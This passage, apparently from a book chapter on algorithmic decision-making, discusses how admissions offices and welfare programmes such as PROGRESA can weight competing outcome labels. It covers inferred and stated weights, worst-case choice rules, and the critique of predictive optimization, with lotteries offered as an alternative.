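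Even deliberately chosen weights may not have the influence the committee expects. Suppose the office measures grades and service in standard deviations and weights them equally. If predictions from the file have a correlation of 0.6 with grades and 0.15 with service, predicted grades vary four times as much as predicted service and largely determine the ranking. This is right if the committee values a standard deviation of each outcome equally, because the file contains little information about who will serve. If an analyst rescales both predictions to the same spread to correct the imbalance, the office will in effect value service four times as highly as grades.

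Composites can also be hard to defend to colleagues. One interviewee in *Measurement as Bricolage* combined several outcomes into a measure of student engagement. Engineers and product managers distrusted it when it suggested that their new features hadn't helped, and the interviewee found a single outcome easier to justify.

### Inferring weights from past decisions

A committee that can't state its weights may have revealed them through its decisions. Suppose a university's admissions committee regularly admits athletes who would gain 5 points from attending ahead of musicians who would gain 10. Its decisions are consistent with counting an athlete's gain at least twice as much as a musician's.

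Björkegren and colleagues turn this reasoning into a statistical method. They write the value of helping household i as

μᵢ × (Δconsumptionᵢ + λ₁ × Δschoolingᵢ + λ₂ × Δhealthᵢ + C),

where each Δ is the improvement that the help would cause. The weight μ is how much the household counts, each λ is the value of an outcome relative to consumption, and C is the value of giving help regardless of its effects. The analyst first uses an experiment to estimate the improvements for each type of household. A second step finds the weights that make the actual ranking of households most likely, allowing for random mistakes.

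The researchers applied the method to PROGRESA, a Mexican programme that began in 1997 and paid poor families who kept up school attendance or medical visits. The government had chosen at random which 320 of 506 villages would join first. Among 6,642 households with children of suitable ages, the programme gave indigenous households 47 per cent higher priority than otherwise similar ones. But indigenous households also gained much more from the money, so the ranking is consistent with giving them 11.7 per cent less weight than other households, although the allocation alone would suggest they were given more.

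The weights can also be run forwards, to see whom the programme would have helped if it had valued only one outcome. The table gives the expected monthly results for the same number of recipients:

| What the policy values | Change in average consumption | School days missed per child | Sick days per young child |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual ranking | – | 0.168 | 0.637 |
| Only schooling | −0.3% | 0.140 | 0.647 |
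| Only health | −0.9% | 0.171 | 0.567 |
| Only consumption | +2.2% | 0.165 | 0.635 |

A policy that gave weight only to schooling would favour richer and smaller households, while one that gave weight only to health or only to consumption would favour indigenous households. The gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the same estimates are used both to select the households and to measure the results.

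The method's main weakness is that it treats consistent mistakes as values. The best estimate was that PROGRESA's ranking implied a slightly positive value for a child's sick day. Even at the upper end of the margin of error, preventing one was worth only 2 per cent of a day's consumption, whereas the researchers' 2021 survey of 315 Mexican residents put the value at 34 per cent. Officials presumably did not want children to be sick, but they had ranked households by a poverty score that was not designed to find the families whose health would improve most. Björkegren and colleagues acknowledge that mistaken beliefs can distort the weights, and suggest that policymakers who dislike the result can change the policy.

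The weights also depend on which outcomes the analyst includes in the formula, because the method assumes that nobody values the ones left out. If officials favour one race and the analyst leaves race out, the bias may appear as a preference for a certain level of income. Like inverse reward design, the method treats an imperfect choice as evidence about what people want, so it needs a good account of the mistakes people make in choosing. It also needs an experiment that includes people the policy would normally exclude. A university, for example, would have to admit some applicants at random. *What Do Policies Value?* (2025), a later revision of the paper, keeps the same approach, but the figures above come from the 2022 version.

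### Stating the weights openly

Rambachan, Kleinberg and colleagues (2020), in *An Economic Approach to Regulating Algorithms*, start with a policymaker who already knows her values. They express these as a social welfare function, which multiplies each person's outcome by a weight and adds up the results. A higher weight for a disadvantaged group expresses a preference for equality. Their procedure has three steps:

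1. Train the most accurate possible model of the recorded label, using everything in the file, including group membership.
2. Convert its predictions into predictions of the criterion, using the policymaker's beliefs about how the two differ.
3. Multiply by the group weights and admit people from the top.

Suppose a model predicts an income of $45,000 for an applicant from a poor district and $55,000 for another applicant. If the committee believes that income understates contributions from poor districts by $15,000, the first applicant's figure becomes $60,000 and she gets the place. If it believes the gap is $5,000, her figure is $50,000, and she gets the place only if her group's weight is more than 1.1 times the other's. The method therefore requires the committee to state its assumption about the label, but income records can't supply that assumption because they fit both beliefs equally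 well.

Rambachan and colleagues prove that the policymaker's concern for equality changes only the third step, not the training. She should also keep every input that helps predict the label. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues find that an accurate input, such as an arrested person's neighbourhood, can make decisions worse, but their finding concerns agencies that use the raw score without correcting for heavier policing. A policymaker who makes that correction in the second step loses nothing by including the neighbourhood.

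An organisation that declines to set weights still takes a position on how to distribute value. *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning* (2025) points out that maximising a plain average, such as accuracy, is one such position because it counts everyone equally.

### Doing acceptably by every label

If the committee still can't agree, it can look for a choice that isn't bad by any plausible label. Under one common rule, it measures how far each option falls short of the best available option on each label, then picks the option whose largest shortfall is smallest. The committee doesn't need to check every weighting of the labels, because the largest shortfall always occurs when a single label has all the weight.

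With one place, the rule chooses Maya. At worst she is 3 points behind the best applicant (on service), while Noah is 7 behind on service and Omar 5 behind on grades and income. With two places, the result is surprising:

| Admitted | Total grades | Total income | Total service | Largest shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maya and Noah | 16 | 14 | 8 | 7 |
| Maya and Omar | 11 | 9 | 15 | 5 |
| Noah and Omar | 13 | 11 | 11 | 4 |

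The rule now rejects Maya, the one applicant who gets a place under every weighting. Noah and Omar are not the best pair under any weighting, but choosing both protects the office if it has chosen the wrong label. If the committee can give each weighting a probability, it should use the average weights, and Maya gets a place whatever the probabilities are. The committee would reject her only if it cared more about avoiding the worst case than about the expected result.

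The rule also gives power to whoever writes the list of plausible labels. Suppose there is one place, and a trustee adds future donations to the list, with predictions of 1 for Maya, 7 for Noah and 5 for Omar. Maya's largest shortfall rises to 6, and the place goes to Omar, whose largest shortfall is still 5. Adding donations to the list is enough to cause this, even if nobody thinks they are important.

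### The case against predicting at all

All these methods assume that the office should rank people by predicted outcomes. In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations usually shouldn't. They define "predictive optimization" as using machine-learned predictions of individuals' futures to make decisions about them. They reviewed 387 articles, reports and web pages, then studied eight prominent systems that predict outcomes such as crime while awaiting trial, job performance and child maltreatment.

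"Against Predictive Optimization" raises seven objections to systems that make decisions about people by predicting their future outcomes. The objections include the mismatch between label and criterion, the gap between a good prediction and a good decision, and the difficulty that people who lose out have in challenging the result. The paper reports at least partial or circumstantial evidence for every objection in every case it examines. It concludes that such systems are presumptively illegitimate, meaning that developers should have to justify them before anyone uses them. The bar is lower when little is at stake, as when a travel agency predicts who might want a holiday.

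The case studies are good evidence that these problems recur in important systems, but they don't show that the alternatives would have made better decisions. Wang and colleagues discuss several alternatives, including lotteries and rules that people have debated, and accept that a flawed system might be legitimate if every alternative is worse.

Their example of a debated rule is the early distribution of COVID-19 vaccines in the United States. Governments could have used a model to rank everyone by risk of death, but they instead used categories such as age group and health-care work. Age was used partly to predict risk, but health-care workers also got priority in recognition of the dangers they had faced. People could understand the categories, argue about them and work out when their turn would come. An admissions office could similarly reserve one place for academic promise and one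 for service, which would admit Noah and Omar. But the goals of such rules are often vague, and well-organised groups can lobby for a category of their own.

In a partial lottery, the office draws names from everyone who meets a minimum standard. The selection formula gives a rough estimate of the loss from doing this. Admitting the top fifth of applicants gains 1.40 × r standard deviations, and drawing the same number at random from the top two-fifths gains 0.97 × r, or about 70 per cent as much. The lottery therefore loses 0.26 standard deviations if the correlation r is 0.6, but only 0.06 if r is 0.15, so the loss is smallest when success is hard to predict. A partial lottery still needs a label because someone has to set the minimum standard. A minimum of 5 for predicted grades would exclude Omar before the draw.

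Defenders of prediction can reply that human judges also use proxies and rarely state them. A reader looking for leadership may be rewarding confident prose or a famous referee. Wang and colleagues themselves describe human judgement as noisy, costly, biased and arbitrary, and note that it doesn't require anyone to spell out their goals. In Dawes's study of an Oregon admissions committee, three equally weighted numbers predicted later faculty ratings better than the committee did. A written label at least gives critics something to test. Obermeyer and colleagues could trace a racial bias in software to its label, health-care cost, because that label was explicit, and the manufacturer could then change it.

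This argument is strong against handing decisions back to unaided readers, but weaker against debated rules, which also make explicit what is rewarded. It also overlooks scale, because readers with different hidden proxies make different mistakes, while a single label can exclude the same people everywhere. An office that keeps human readers can apply some of the same checks to them. For instance, if they choose Omar over Noah, the office can give other readers the same two files without the essays to find out whether Omar won on his record of service or on his writing.
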